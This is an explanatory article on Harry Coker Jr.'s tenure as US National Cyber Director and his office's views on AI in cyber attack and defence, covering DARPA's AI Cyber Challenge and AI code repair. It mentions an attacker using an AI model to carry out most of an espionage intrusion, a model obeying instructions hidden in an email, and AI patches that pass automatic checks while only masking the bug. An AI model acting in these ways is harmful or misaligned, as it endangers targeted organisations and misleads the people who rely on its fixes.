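# Harry Coker Jr. on AI security and cyber defense as US National Cyber Director

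## Coker's career, his office and his 2023 Senate hearing

Harry Coker Jr. is a retired American naval officer and intelligence official who served as US National Cyber Director, the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity, from December 2023 to January 2025. He was the second Senate-confirmed director. During his thirteen months in office, the federal government was writing its first broad policies on artificial intelligence (AI), and officials had to judge how much the technology would help people attack computer networks and how much it would help people defend them. Coker had a say in that judgment, but he was not an AI specialist, and his views on AI make up little of his public record. Several of his main speeches barely mention the subject or omit it.

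### From the Navy to the White House

Coker went to high school in Parsons, Kansas. His father was a Navy chief who later became an educator, and his parents raised nine children, as he told the Senate in his *Written Statement of Harry Coker, Jr.* (2023). A Navy recruiter visited the school, and Coker went on to the US Naval Academy. He later earned degrees from the Naval Postgraduate School and Georgetown University's law school. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, he served in the Navy as a surface warfare officer at sea and an engineering duty officer, and held various jobs in the intelligence community. He retired as a commander in 2000, after 20 years, according to The Record's *Coker*, an interview from after he left office.

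He then spent 17 years at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), in leadership posts on its scientific and digital sides. His official White House biography highlights his jobs as deputy director of the agency's public affairs office and as director of the Open Source Enterprise, the CIA's arm for using publicly available information. Open-source work starts with more material than any staff can read, a problem that came up again in his first public answer about AI.

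In 2017 Coker moved to the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spy agency, as executive director, its third-ranking post. He served on a joint duty assignment, which places an officer of one intelligence agency in another. He left government in 2019, then worked on the national security side of Joe Biden's presidential transition in 2020, became a senior fellow at Auburn University's McCrary Institute, and advised companies. Military Times also lists him as an operating partner at C5 Capital, a London firm that invests in cybersecurity, energy security and space businesses.

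Biden nominated Coker in July 2023. The first director, Chris Inglis, had left in February, and Kemba Walden had run the office since then as acting director. Many lawmakers and experts wanted Walden as the permanent director. CyberScoop's *Coker tells Senate committee that he'd follow ONCD's current path if confirmed* (2023) cites a Washington Post report that personal debts were the reason the White House did not consider Walden. MeriTalk says that Walden withdrew from consideration. Coker was much less well known. CyberScoop noted that he had made few public appearances before his Senate hearing, so there is little earlier record of his views on AI or anything else.

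### An office that advises and coordinates

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is a small office in the White House. Congress created it in January 2021 through that year's defense authorization act, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The idea came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, an advisory body that Congress had set up. Responsibility for cybersecurity was spread across many agencies, and the commission's supporters wanted "one throat to choke," as Senator Angus King put it, meaning one official who would answer for all of it.

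The National Cyber Director has limited powers. Under the statute, which GovInfo publishes, the director serves at the president's pleasure, acts under the president's "authority, direction, and control," and has duties to advise and coordinate. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight of the National Cyber Director* concludes that none of these duties gives the director more legal authority than an ordinary presidential aide has. The director cannot make a department replace an insecure system, and cannot regulate a software company. A separate Lawfare explainer adds that the job excludes military cyber attacks and intelligence operations. The job does cover cybersecurity and "associated emerging technology issues," where AI naturally fits.

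The office does have access to the president and some influence over money. Each year, ONCD and the Office of Management and Budget, which draws up the president's budget, tell agencies what their cybersecurity spending should favor. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington research institute, reported that in the office's first years, agencies refused to align their budgets with its directions and the office had turf battles with the National Security Council, the White House staff for foreign and defense policy. The Biden administration had contributed to these conflicts by giving that council its own senior post for cyber policy, a post Fox News noted when Coker took over. A director in this position could argue for an AI policy and try to coordinate agencies' work on it, but could not impose one.

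Coker seems to have understood this. At his confirmation hearing, he repeated others' comparison of ONCD to a coach, with "other players on the field."

### The strategy he inherited

ONCD led the work on the National Cybersecurity Strategy, which the administration issued in March 2023, nine months before Coker's confirmation. At his hearing, Coker summed up the strategy as two shifts. The official transcript is the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Nominations of Harry Coker, Jr., Jeff Rezmovic, and Suzanne E. Summerlin* (2024).

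The first shift moves responsibility for defending cyberspace toward those more capable of it. Senator Maggie Hassan gave the example of an attack on a children's hospital by hackers sponsored by the Iranian government. The FBI director had told the same committee that week how his agents helped stop the attack, and Hassan identified the hospital as Boston Children's. A hospital holds private records and runs machines that keep people alive, but it has few resources to defend itself against a foreign state. Coker said that under the strategy, stronger organizations should take on some of the hospital's burden. Federal agencies could, for instance, pass on specific warnings and help hospitals build and test their defenses. He saw it as part of ONCD's job to make sure weaker organizations knew such help existed.

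The strategy's second shift is to make long-term investment in security worthwhile for software companies. A company usually gains more from releasing software early than from making it carefully, and its customers deal with the flaws later. The strategy aims to have companies build in protection before they sell, a principle known as secure by design. Coker said products should be "secure to market" as well as first to market, and that the government could create incentives for this, but he did not say which ones.

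An implementation plan followed the strategy in July 2023. It split the work into 69 initiatives with milestones and, by Coker's count, made about 18 departments and agencies responsible for them. Coker had managed government programs himself and clearly liked this part of the plan, telling the senators, "If you cannot measure it, you cannot manage it."

Much of the strategy concerns critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, pipelines and telecommunications whose failure would endanger the country. As Senator Jacky Rosen pointed out, private companies own or control most of it in the United States, so the government can defend it only with their cooperation. Coker said he had seen supposed partnerships in which officials took a company's information and gave nothing back. He preferred to think of companies as a combatant command on the front line, with ONCD and other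 federal bodies in support, though he called the analogy imperfect. The Washington Times (2023) observed that federal cyber officials tend to dislike such military comparisons because they fear giving attackers a new reason to target civilian networks.

Both shifts could in principle apply to AI. The companies that build the most powerful models are among the most capable firms in the world, and they too are racing to be first to market. Coker did not make that connection at the hearing. The strategy did little to prompt it, since Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that AI had "barely received any mention" in the strategy.

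### The answer on AI

The hearing on November 2, 2023 lasted 79 minutes and covered three nominees for unrelated jobs. Coker's opening remarks dealt with hostile states and criminals, unfilled cybersecurity jobs, aging computer systems and "the challenge of securely designing the products of the future." He did not mention AI in those remarks or in his written statement.

AI came up only because Blumenthal, the last senator to ask questions, raised it. Three days earlier, Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which set AI tasks for agencies across the government. Blumenthal mentioned malicious deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio), infrastructure security, the protection of AI models and foreign adversaries' use of AI. He then asked Coker which issues he would focus on as director and what the country should do about the risks.

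Coker said that AI, "like many emerging technologies, has pros and cons," and started with the benefits. Cybersecurity depends on so much data, he said, that analysts need AI to work through it and quickly find what defenders can act on. He said AI "can and must support cybersecurity" in this area.

He did not explain the mechanism, but it is familiar. A large network constantly produces records of who logged in, which machine contacted which, and what files changed. An intruder leaves traces in a tiny fraction of them. Software that has learned what normal activity looks like can pick out the records that do not fit, and a human analyst can then review those in time to respond. Security companies were selling such tools well before 2023, so Coker's answer was a safe one. It was also the answer one would expect from a man who had run the CIA's open-source arm, though he did not mention that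 experience.

Coker had much less to say about the dangers. He said there were "other sides that we need to be concerned about," and admitted that he had not finished reading the executive order, which ran to over 100 pages. From what he had seen "at a top level," he said, the order recognized the concerns, and they ought to be a focus along with the benefits. Nextgov's *Cyber Director nominee talks AI, collaboration at confirmation hearing* described the admission as rather brave to make under oath, though many technology policy specialists in Washington could have said the same that week. That seems fair, since he had had only three days to read the order and was not yet in office. Still, Blumenthal had raised four specific problems, and Coker addressed none of them.

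Blumenthal tried again, asking what assignments the order would give Coker if the Senate confirmed him. Coker named one, a seat for ONCD on the White House AI Council, which was to coordinate AI policy among agencies. Blumenthal then asked what kept him up at night about the 2024 presidential election. Coker talked about making sure that state and local governments, which run American elections, knew what federal help they could get in testing their systems and learning of threats. He did not bring up fake recordings of candidates, though Blumenthal had already mentioned malicious deepfakes in general terms.

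At the November 2023 hearing, Coker, who would become the next National Cyber Director, named one concrete use of AI, for defenders, and acknowledged in general terms that AI carried risks. The exchange is too short to show a settled doctrine and is mainly useful as a baseline.

Senators also sent Coker written questions before and after the hearing. The hearing record lists his replies, but its online text edition omits the appendix that contains them, so the spoken exchange may not include everything he told the committee about AI.

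### Priorities, the censorship dispute and the vote

Coker said far more about people. He called them "most important, not just professionally but personally," and MeriTalk's report of the hearing led with his promise to put the workforce first. He wanted more cyber skills among Americans in general, an end to requiring a four-year degree for every cyber job, and recruitment in places the government had neglected. He said rural Kansas had been one such place, and that he had not heard of the Naval Academy until it came recruiting there. He also promised to work with companies, Congress and local governments, and to mostly continue what Inglis and Walden had begun.

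Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked the sharpest questions, which were about *Missouri v. Biden*. In that case, a federal appeals court had found that the White House and several agencies violated the First Amendment by pressing social media companies to remove posts. (The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue.) Hawley said officials often cite cybersecurity as a reason to censor, and he asked whether Coker would refuse to take part. None of these questions concerned AI, although Hawley was working with Blumenthal on AI legislation at the time.

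Coker replied that ONCD had no role in such matters and dealt with "the digital infrastructure and the digital ecosystem." He said he would meet any company that could help make that infrastructure easier to defend. He added that he personally did not believe in censorship and was a strong proponent of the First and Fourth Amendments, "free speech and privacy." When Hawley pressed him, he recalled that he had first sworn an oath to the Constitution at 17. Hawley told him he would be "a breath of fresh air" in that White House. Coker limited his office's role to the security of systems and excluded what people say on them, which leaves much of the public worry about deepfakes outside its scope.

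The committee advanced the nomination 8 to 2 on November 15 (Friedman, 2023, *Senate panel advances Coker nomination for national cyber director to floor vote*). Some Republicans still worried that the office might pressure social media companies. The full Senate confirmed Coker 59 to 40 on December 12, 2023, ending a ten-month vacancy.

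## The May 2024 report on AI and the threat from hostile states

On May 7, 2024, six months after Coker's Senate hearing, the Office of the National Cyber Director published its *2024 Report on the Cybersecurity Posture of the United States* (the posture report). The report gives a fuller account of AI than Coker had given Blumenthal. About one of the 29 pages in its main text discusses AI as a trend, and Coker's signed letter at the front does not mention AI.

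Federal law requires the director to report to the president, the national security adviser and Congress on the nation's "cybersecurity posture", meaning its ability to identify, protect against, detect, respond to and recover from intrusions that could amount to a significant attack. The director must also assess whether national cyber policy works and whether agencies are carrying it out. The law also requires an account of threats to the country, including new technologies that may affect national security, prosperity or the rule of law, and AI fits under that requirement. The May 2024 report is the first edition and covers 2023 and early 2024.

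It is unclear how much of the text is Coker's own. According to MeriTalk, Walden announced the report in September 2023, when she was acting director and the Senate had not yet held a hearing on Coker. Many agencies contributed to the work the report describes. The AI pages are best read as his office's position, which he endorsed.

The report's main finding was that the country's cybersecurity had improved. Coker repeated it two weeks later in *National Cyber Director Coker Remarks at the McCrary Institute at Auburn University* (2024). The chief evidence was that agencies had finished 33 of the 36 tasks due by then under the National Cybersecurity Strategy's implementation plan. That count measures government activity rather than safety. In 2023 the FBI's complaint center received 22 percent more ransomware reports than the year before, and the reported costs rose by 74 percent.

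### Last of five trends

ONCD identified five trends that had changed the risks of 2023. It listed AI last, after critical infrastructure risks, ransomware, supply chains and commercial spyware, and the White House fact sheet kept the same order. ONCD did not present the order as a ranking, but the AI entry differs in kind from the other four.

The other four entries describe harm that attackers had already done. Ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment, had begun threatening to publish the data too. In December 2023 Russia's foreign intelligence service targeted servers that programmers use to assemble and test software, presumably to alter the code before it reached customers. Private firms were selling spyware that can monitor a phone remotely, and some foreign governments had used it against American officials. In the AI entry, ONCD named no AI-assisted attack,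 no group behind one and no figure for losses, and wrote mostly about what the technology "could" or "may" do.

### AI for defenders

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) discussed AI's benefits first, as Coker had at his Senate hearing. Security teams had long used machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, to filter email and identify malicious programs. ONCD wrote that newer tools "could eventually" help them spot abnormal network traffic more efficiently. Coker had told the senators much the same thing.

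The office also expected AI to help coordinate the defense of complex systems but gave no example. Many organizations keep some systems on their own premises and others in the cloud, and ONCD noted elsewhere in the report that this mix makes it harder to log activity and check identities, so intruders can get in undetected. One example might be software that follows an account across both environments to close some of those gaps.

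The third benefit was relief for a workforce "already stretched thin." Coker told Congress in January 2024 that over half a million cyber jobs were open, but ONCD did not estimate how much work AI could take on. It also hoped that AI tools would help find and repair flaws in code.

All of this was rightly cautious for early 2024, but it was short on practical detail. A hospital or water company reading these paragraphs would learn that useful tools might exist one day, but not which to buy or what to ask a seller.

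### AI for attackers

ONCD was more definite about what attackers could already do. It wrote that LLMs can quickly and cheaply produce persuasive text, images, audio and video in different languages, and aim them at narrow groups of people. The obvious use is phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Criminals used to have to choose between sending one clumsy message to many people and writing a careful one to a single target. Language models remove much of that tradeoff, and foreign senders no longer give themselves away with bad English.

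The Office of the National Cyber Director thought that criminals, politically motivated hackers and others with little money or skill might use these abilities for phishing and for information operations, which try to sway public opinion. This fits the strategy Coker was defending. In his written *Testimony of Harry Coker, Jr* (2024) to a House committee that January, he had called a system "too brittle" if one wrong click on a phishing email could bring it down. AI makes that click more likely, which strengthens the case for taking the burden of security off the person reading the email, though neither Coker's testimony nor the report's pages on AI made this connection.

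The report also describes dangers that have less to do with breaking into networks. ONCD wrote that AI already helps authoritarian governments run surveillance and censorship, and so target journalists, dissidents and human rights defenders more efficiently. It also warned that AI without safeguards could make it easier to extract and exploit personal data and to identify the people it describes.

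ONCD called for safeguards against misuse in data, computing and algorithms, which it called the core elements of AI. It described building in protection only as an "opportunity" and did not say who should do it or by when. The closest it came to a concrete measure was eight pages later, with a rule the Commerce Department had proposed in January 2024. The rule would make companies that rent out computing power prevent foreign customers from using it for malicious cyber activity.

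### What the AI pages leave out

The AI entry does not cover attacks on AI systems themselves, such as stealing a model, tampering with the data it learns from, or feeding it inputs that make it misbehave. Blumenthal had raised the protection of AI models with Coker six months earlier. The report from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) addresses the subject only near the end, in a summary of Executive Order 14110, which required developers of certain models to report to the Commerce Department how well they could defend against sophisticated attackers. ONCD therefore knew of the problem but did not treat it as part of the trend.

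A bigger gap, in hindsight, is the report's omission of AI that carries out an intrusion itself, finding a weakness and moving through a network with little human help. ONCD envisioned AI writing phishing messages while people still did the breaking in. *Unpacking the National Cyber Director's Posture Report*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, went further, warning that adversaries could use AI to "automate and scale their attacks." The piece called ONCD's treatment of emerging technology "particularly insightful," which seems generous, since the piece's own sentence on automation was sharper than anything in the report's pages on AI.

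The report's outlook also does not mention AI, even for a new federal data system to automate the analysis of malicious activity, where AI would seem an obvious fit. The system was one of six efforts that ONCD said would need special attention in the coming year. Another was the move to encryption that future quantum computers cannot break.

### Volt Typhoon and Coker's warnings about China

In his first months in office, Coker's public warnings about foreign states centered on China, and particularly on Volt Typhoon, a private company's name for a group of hackers who work for the Chinese state. American agencies and their foreign partners had published a joint warning about the group in May 2023. They were alarmed that it had entered infrastructure that held little worth spying on, but whose failure could hurt civilians and slow down the military. Officials call this pre-positioning, which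 means gaining access in peacetime to use it in a war.

The fullest public discussion took place on January 31, 2024, at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), published as *The CCP Cyber Threat to the American Homeland and National Security* (2024). Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said the hackers had reached about two dozen critical organizations, including some in Hawaii and Guam, and had tried to enter the Texas power grid. Jen Easterly led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian organizations defend themselves. She said her teams had found and removed Chinese intrusions in aviation, water, energy and transportation, and that these were probably "just the tip of the iceberg."

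At the hearing, FBI director Christopher Wray announced that his agents, with a court's permission, had cut the group off from hundreds of routers it had used to hide its activity. Many were old devices in homes and small offices. Wray also said that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all those staff worked only on China.

Coker had been in the job for little more than a month when he told the committee that Volt Typhoon wanted, early in a conflict, "to disrupt our military's ability to mobilize" and to damage systems that Americans rely on. In his written statement, he said that if Beijing feared a major conflict was imminent, it would almost certainly consider an aggressive cyber operation using this kind of access. The operation would aim to hamper US decisions and the movement of US forces, and so deter the United States from acting. Asked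 about China's motives, Coker said that it wanted to supplant the United States, but also that Washington should manage the competition to avoid a conflict.

Coker did not mention AI in his written statement or at any point in the hearing, though others did. Representative Ritchie Torres asked what could prepare the country for a world in which advanced AI let "anyone anywhere" attack critical infrastructure. Easterly answered somewhat heatedly that AI would probably be "the most powerful weapon of our generation," that profit-driven companies controlled it, and that the country needed guardrails and eventually regulation. She called AI and China two "generational issues." Wray said that AI would make foreign influence campaigns more effective and that China was trying to steal American AI technology.

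Moments later, Torres asked who was in charge of coordinating cyber policy, and Coker replied that by law his office was. A colleague had just described AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure as a problem for the whole government, and Coker did not add to that, though no member asked him by name about AI. When two members invited the whole panel to discuss AI and elections, he let the others answer.

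One reason may be that Coker described the strategy to the committee as "threat-agnostic, technology-agnostic," meaning that it should work whoever attacks and whatever tools they use. Easterly's testimony supports this approach. She told the members that Chinese hackers had exploited "very basic flaws" and were hard to detect because they behaved like ordinary system administrators. Officials did not credit the group's success to AI. Better routers and more careful software would have hindered the group, and would also hinder attackers who use AI. But the approach does not help anyone decide how fast to act, and flaws that were tolerable last year may no longer be if AI makes attacks easier.

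A week after the hearing, on February 7, Coker spoke to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, in what Cybersecurity Dive called his first major speech in Washington since his confirmation. He gave companies the same warning, that Chinese hackers were working to get into critical infrastructure "with the focus on disruption or destruction," according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Czar Coker Warns Private Sector of China’s Cyber Threat* (2024). The passages that the two outlets quoted are about access and military mobilization, not AI.

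By his October speech in Singapore, Coker had broadened the warning to hostile states in general. The prepared text, which the White House published, describes them gaining access to infrastructure "around the globe" and mentions disinformation meant to destabilize democracies. The speech does not mention AI, although his office had said five months earlier that AI could produce such material cheaply. Coker listed internet routing, memory-safe software and quantum computing as technical challenges that call for a global response.

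Coker did not link hostile states to AI in the House testimony or the Singapore text. The posture report comes closer, but only on surveillance and censorship. ONCD discussed Volt Typhoon and AI in separate entries and did not consider how Volt Typhoon might use AI.

### The evidence since

ONCD's prediction about cheap content held up well. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, reported that China, Russia and Iran had all used AI-generated material to try to influence public opinion during the 2024 elections. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security found that criminals were using AI to improve their capabilities. ONCD may have been wrong to emphasize attackers with few resources, since states with large budgets also found the tools useful.

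The omission of AI-run intrusions looks worse. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group had used its Claude model against roughly 30 organizations around the world and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. The campaign shows a state using AI for most of an intrusion, eighteen months after ONCD had written about AI attacks almost entirely in terms of persuasion. Because it was espionage, it does not show China using AI for the kind of pre-positioning for sabotage seen in Volt Typhoon.

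Campaigns run this way also change the meaning of Wray's 50-to-1 ratio, because he was counting people. A government that can hand much of the work to AI is less limited by how many hackers it employs. The same is true of defenders who have the models and are allowed to use them.

Many of the places that worried Coker have few people to work on defense. Easterly told the House Select Committee on the CCP that at some small utilities, the two people who handle security also do the administration or finances.

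## Secure software, AI that repairs code, and the cyber workforce

A small utility has little time to deal with flawed software, so ONCD put much of its technical work into stopping flaws before products reached customers, which is the aim of secure by design. For example, a software maker chooses a programming language once, and that choice affects every customer.

### Memory safety and "building codes"

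Heartbleed, which became public in 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites use to encrypt traffic. To check that a server was still connected, another computer could send it a short piece of text, along with a number giving the text's length, and ask for the text back. OpenSSL did not check that the number matched the text's actual length. An attacker could send five letters, claim to have sent 60,000, and get back the five letters plus whatever lay next to them in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

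OpenSSL's programmers wrote it in C, which lets a program read past the end of its data. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java block this mistake automatically. In software written in unsafe languages, memory errors account for up to 70 percent of the vulnerabilities that makers patch and publicly catalogue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Urges Tech Industry to Eliminate Memory Safety Vulnerabilities*.

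On February 26, 2024, ONCD published a technical paper on the problem, *Back to the Building Blocks*. In it, ONCD asked technology makers to adopt memory-safe languages and researchers to find better ways to measure software security. Better measurement matters because buyers have no reason to pay more for secure software if they cannot tell which software is secure. In the White House (2024) announcement, Coker called the move to memory-safe languages a "hard problem" and said the country had a responsibility to tackle it. His colleague Anjana Rajan, who led ONCD's work on technology security, traced famous attacks from 1988 to 2023 to memory errors.

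The idea seems to have come from Coker's staff. He later said he had been "a bit surprised" that a White House office would produce something so technical, and that the research behind it had convinced him. The paper also led to a workshop in Seattle that July, where dozens of scientists and engineers discussed remedies (White House, *Technical Community Convenes to Accelerate Innovation on Memory Safe Technologies*, 2024).

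Coker explained the wider principle most fully in his farewell speech of January 7, 2025 (White House, 2025). He said that cities need building codes as well as firefighters, so that fewer fires start and buildings survive the ones that do, and he wanted the same for software. He cited as evidence of progress the more than 260 technology companies that had signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge, a promise to reduce flaws before products go on sale. He also said that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had announced about $250 million for work in line with *Back to the Building Blocks*.

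The comparison is a good one, except that building codes are legally binding and the pledge is not, which is a weakness in the policy. Coker said in the same speech that a "voluntary-only approach" had clearly not been enough for pipelines and other critical infrastructure. For software makers, the closest thing to enforcement was legal liability for harm caused by flaws in their products. ONCD drafted several liability options and left them to the next administration and Congress.

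In the February announcement and the farewell speech, Coker applied these principles to software in general, not AI systems in particular. He mentioned AI once in the speech, alongside quantum computing, as a hard problem that needs partnerships. Memory-safe languages would help protect the software that runs AI systems, but they would not stop a model from following a malicious instruction hidden in an email it reads. A building code for AI would need its own rules, and Coker did not offer any in the announcement or the speech.

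### What ONCD expected from AI

In the posture report, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) considered how AI might make other software safer. It wrote that LLMs had some fluency in programming languages but "cannot yet generate commercially useful secure code without human intervention." It thought developers might use AI to find vulnerabilities in new code and suggest fixes, and that more mature tools might also rewrite widely used software in a memory-safe language.

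That last idea addresses the main practical obstacle to carrying out *Back to the Building Blocks*. A company can write its next product in Rust, but it may also have millions of lines of old C that work well enough and would take years to rewrite by hand. If AI could rewrite that code cheaply and correctly, the company would have much less reason to leave it alone.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

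The government was already running a large test of the more modest claim that AI could find and fix flaws. DARPA began the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) in 2023 with the health research agency ARPA-H. Contestants built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software. According to Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that took part, people could not help the systems once a round had started.

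The most detailed account is *SoK* (2026), by Zhang, Park and colleagues, who had access to all seven finalists' code and the competition's records. Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team.

Most of the finalists' systems searched for flaws in two ways. The older one is fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program many slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing is fast, but its changes are random, so it may never reach a flaw behind a check that, for example, only a properly formatted PDF can pass. The other method uses LLMs, which can read the code, work out what input format it requires and write a matching input. The teams combined the two methods, so even an LLM's failed attempts gave the fuzzer better starting points.

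After finding a crash, a system tried to repair it. It prompted an LLM for a fix, rebuilt the program, and reran the crashing input to see whether it still caused a crash. Most systems also ran the project's own tests to check that the fix had not broken anything else. If an attempt failed, the system gave the LLM the error and had it try again. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, ran eight different repair agents and stopped when one of them produced a fix that passed.

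DARPA's scoring reflected how much of a developer's time each result would save. Teams earned up to two points for an input that proved a flaw was real and up to six for a working repair. They could earn up to seven more by correctly linking the flaw, its repair and any related warning, but lost points for a wrong link. Late answers earned as little as half the points. Teams were also penalized for inaccuracy, mildly at first and then more steeply. A team lost about 6 percent of its points on a task if half its submissions were wrong, and 13 percent if 60 percent were.

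### The 2024 semifinal and the 2025 final

The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. Organizers planted flaws in versions of five real projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. According to DARPA (2024), the competing systems found 22 of the planted flaws and repaired 15. They also found one real bug, in the database program SQLite3. The top seven teams won $2 million each and a place in the final.

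Team Atlanta won the final a year later and took $4 million. Trail of Bits came second, and Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, came third. The systems ran unaided for about 143 hours. Together they found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The table compares these results with the semifinal's, using totals and repair times from program manager Carney's slides for the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

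| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to repair | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The improvement is large, but better AI does not explain all of it. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw itself before earning credit for repairing it, and Zhang and colleagues report that DARPA dropped this rule for the final. DARPA also gave teams far more computing power and a standard way to set up each project. The totals combine seven teams' work, so they overstate what a user of any one system could expect.

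AI was not responsible for every find. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing without any LLM on the same 63 planted flaws, it found 34. Six of the seven finalists' systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that the fuzzing had missed, and the researchers attribute most of that advantage to LLMs. But reliability explained more of the gap between teams than clever use of AI did. Building Wireshark, a network analysis program with 4.9 million lines of code, took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped two of the leading systems. Team Atlanta's system kept running and scored almost 80 percent more than the runner-up.

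The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 flaws and 11 repairs, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 repairs. All 11 repairs in DARPA's count were in Java, a memory-safe language, as were 23 of the 63 planted flaws. Memory safety removes one large class of mistakes, but a program in a memory-safe language can still, for example, let an outsider open a private file.

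DARPA gave the average cost as about $152 per task. According to Carney's slides, a "task" could be any scoring result, including a correct verdict on a scanner's warning, so $152 is not the average cost of a repair. The teams spent about $359,000 in all, or more than $8,000 for each of the 43 repaired flaws. That overstates the cost in normal use because seven teams were often doing the same work. Even so, it is a modest price for fixing a serious flaw in software that a hospital or bank relies on.

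### AI code repair in late 2026

The final showed that AI could repair many flaws with no human help. Fifteen months earlier, ONCD had been cautious about AI writing secure code, which is a harder job than fixing a known crash. Even for repairs, the hard part is knowing whether the fix is right.

Zhang and colleagues had experts examine fixes for the contest's flaws written by two simpler AI tools, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code. Between 38 and 46 percent of the fixes that had passed every automatic check were wrong. Some hid the symptom, for instance by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting its cause. One stopped an image program from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colors at their edges. The more accurate contest systems still got 16 to 21 percent of their fixes wrong.

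AI repair has since moved into everyday use. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. CodeMender also rewrites existing code to remove whole classes of flaws, which comes close to what ONCD had hoped for. Google's free flaw-finding service sends newly found crashes straight to CodeMender for repair. Google's *From finding to fixing* acknowledged that many AI-written patches take up more of open-source maintainers' time than they save.

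Security researchers disagree about how often the best models get difficult repairs right. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study for the password company 1Password, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a repair as a success only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change the program's behavior. The models met that standard 26 percent of the time, according to Wheeler's guide for developers, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*. Wheeler also reports a rebuttal from Trail of Bits, which objected that some of the prompts had told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbidden them to run tests. By its count, 86 percent of the patches blocked the attack the researchers had supplied.

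Both figures can be right, because blocking one attack is a much weaker test than removing the flaw. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports the same problem in benchmarks, which often count a patch as a success when it stops the crash but leaves the bug. The 26 percent figure also comes from deliberately hard cases and models available in mid-2026, so it is a poor guide to routine repairs or newer models.

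Software flaws have become so easy to find that the reports are a burden. In May 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos model had identified more than 10,000 software flaws and that fixing flaws was now harder than finding them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes one attempt to address this, a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent these privately to six projects.

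ONCD's May 2024 sentence is therefore partly out of date. AI now writes a lot of commercially useful code, but difficult security repairs still need a person who can tell good repairs from bad ones.

### Coker at DEF CON

Coker spoke at DEF CON on August 10, 2024, while the conference was hosting the AIxCC semifinal. His prepared text (White House, 2024) mentions neither AI nor the contest. He praised security researchers, defended *Back to the Building Blocks* and announced a study of how much open-source code critical infrastructure uses. He also said that "tiny bands of volunteers" maintained vital software on almost no money. AIxCC was meant to help these volunteers, and two years later they were receiving the flood of AI reports.

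After the speech, he talked on stage with Jay Healey, a former White House cyber official. Coker listed memory safety, internet routing, firmware and open-source software as topics for the conversation. The conference program, in InfoconDB's *Fireside Chat with Jay Healey and National Cyber Director Harry Coker, Jr* (2024), emphasized the security of space systems. Neither Coker's list nor the program included AI, though it may still have come up.

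Other officials at the conference, including Jen Easterly of CISA and Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, did endorse using AI to find vulnerabilities, according to Mitchell (2024) in *Top U.S. cyber officials embrace AI for hunting system vulnerabilities*. Easterly added that the government also had to address the risks to critical infrastructure. DARPA and ARPA-H were responsible for the contest. It was reasonable for Coker to talk about memory safety, his own office's project, but he passed up an obvious chance to connect it with the government's biggest experiment in AI repair.

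### Half a million open jobs

In January 2024, Coker told Congress that the country had over half a million open cyber jobs. That same month, he told students near Baltimore that about 16,000 of those vacancies were in their region (*National Cyber Director Coker Remarks at the Community College of Baltimore County*, 2024). In his farewell speech a year later, he put the national figure at about 500,000. Both national figures are rounded, but they do not suggest that the gap closed much while he was in office.

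His main remedy was skills-based hiring, choosing people for what they can do rather than for their degrees. ONCD worked with the government's personnel and budget offices to apply this to federal staff and contractors. By January 2025, it had also collected commitments from more than 180 companies, colleges and other organizations outside government, up from about 70 a year earlier. Together they had pledged to spend $110 million on training and hire more than 35,000 people, about one for every fourteen vacancies.

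In Baltimore, Coker gave the example of his colleague Ayan Islam, who had studied business and then law. After attending a job fair that a congressman had organized, she got a job in the cyber division of the Department of Homeland Security. She later joined ONCD to work on recruitment. Her career supports his point that a technical degree is not the only way into cyber work, though she did have a university education.

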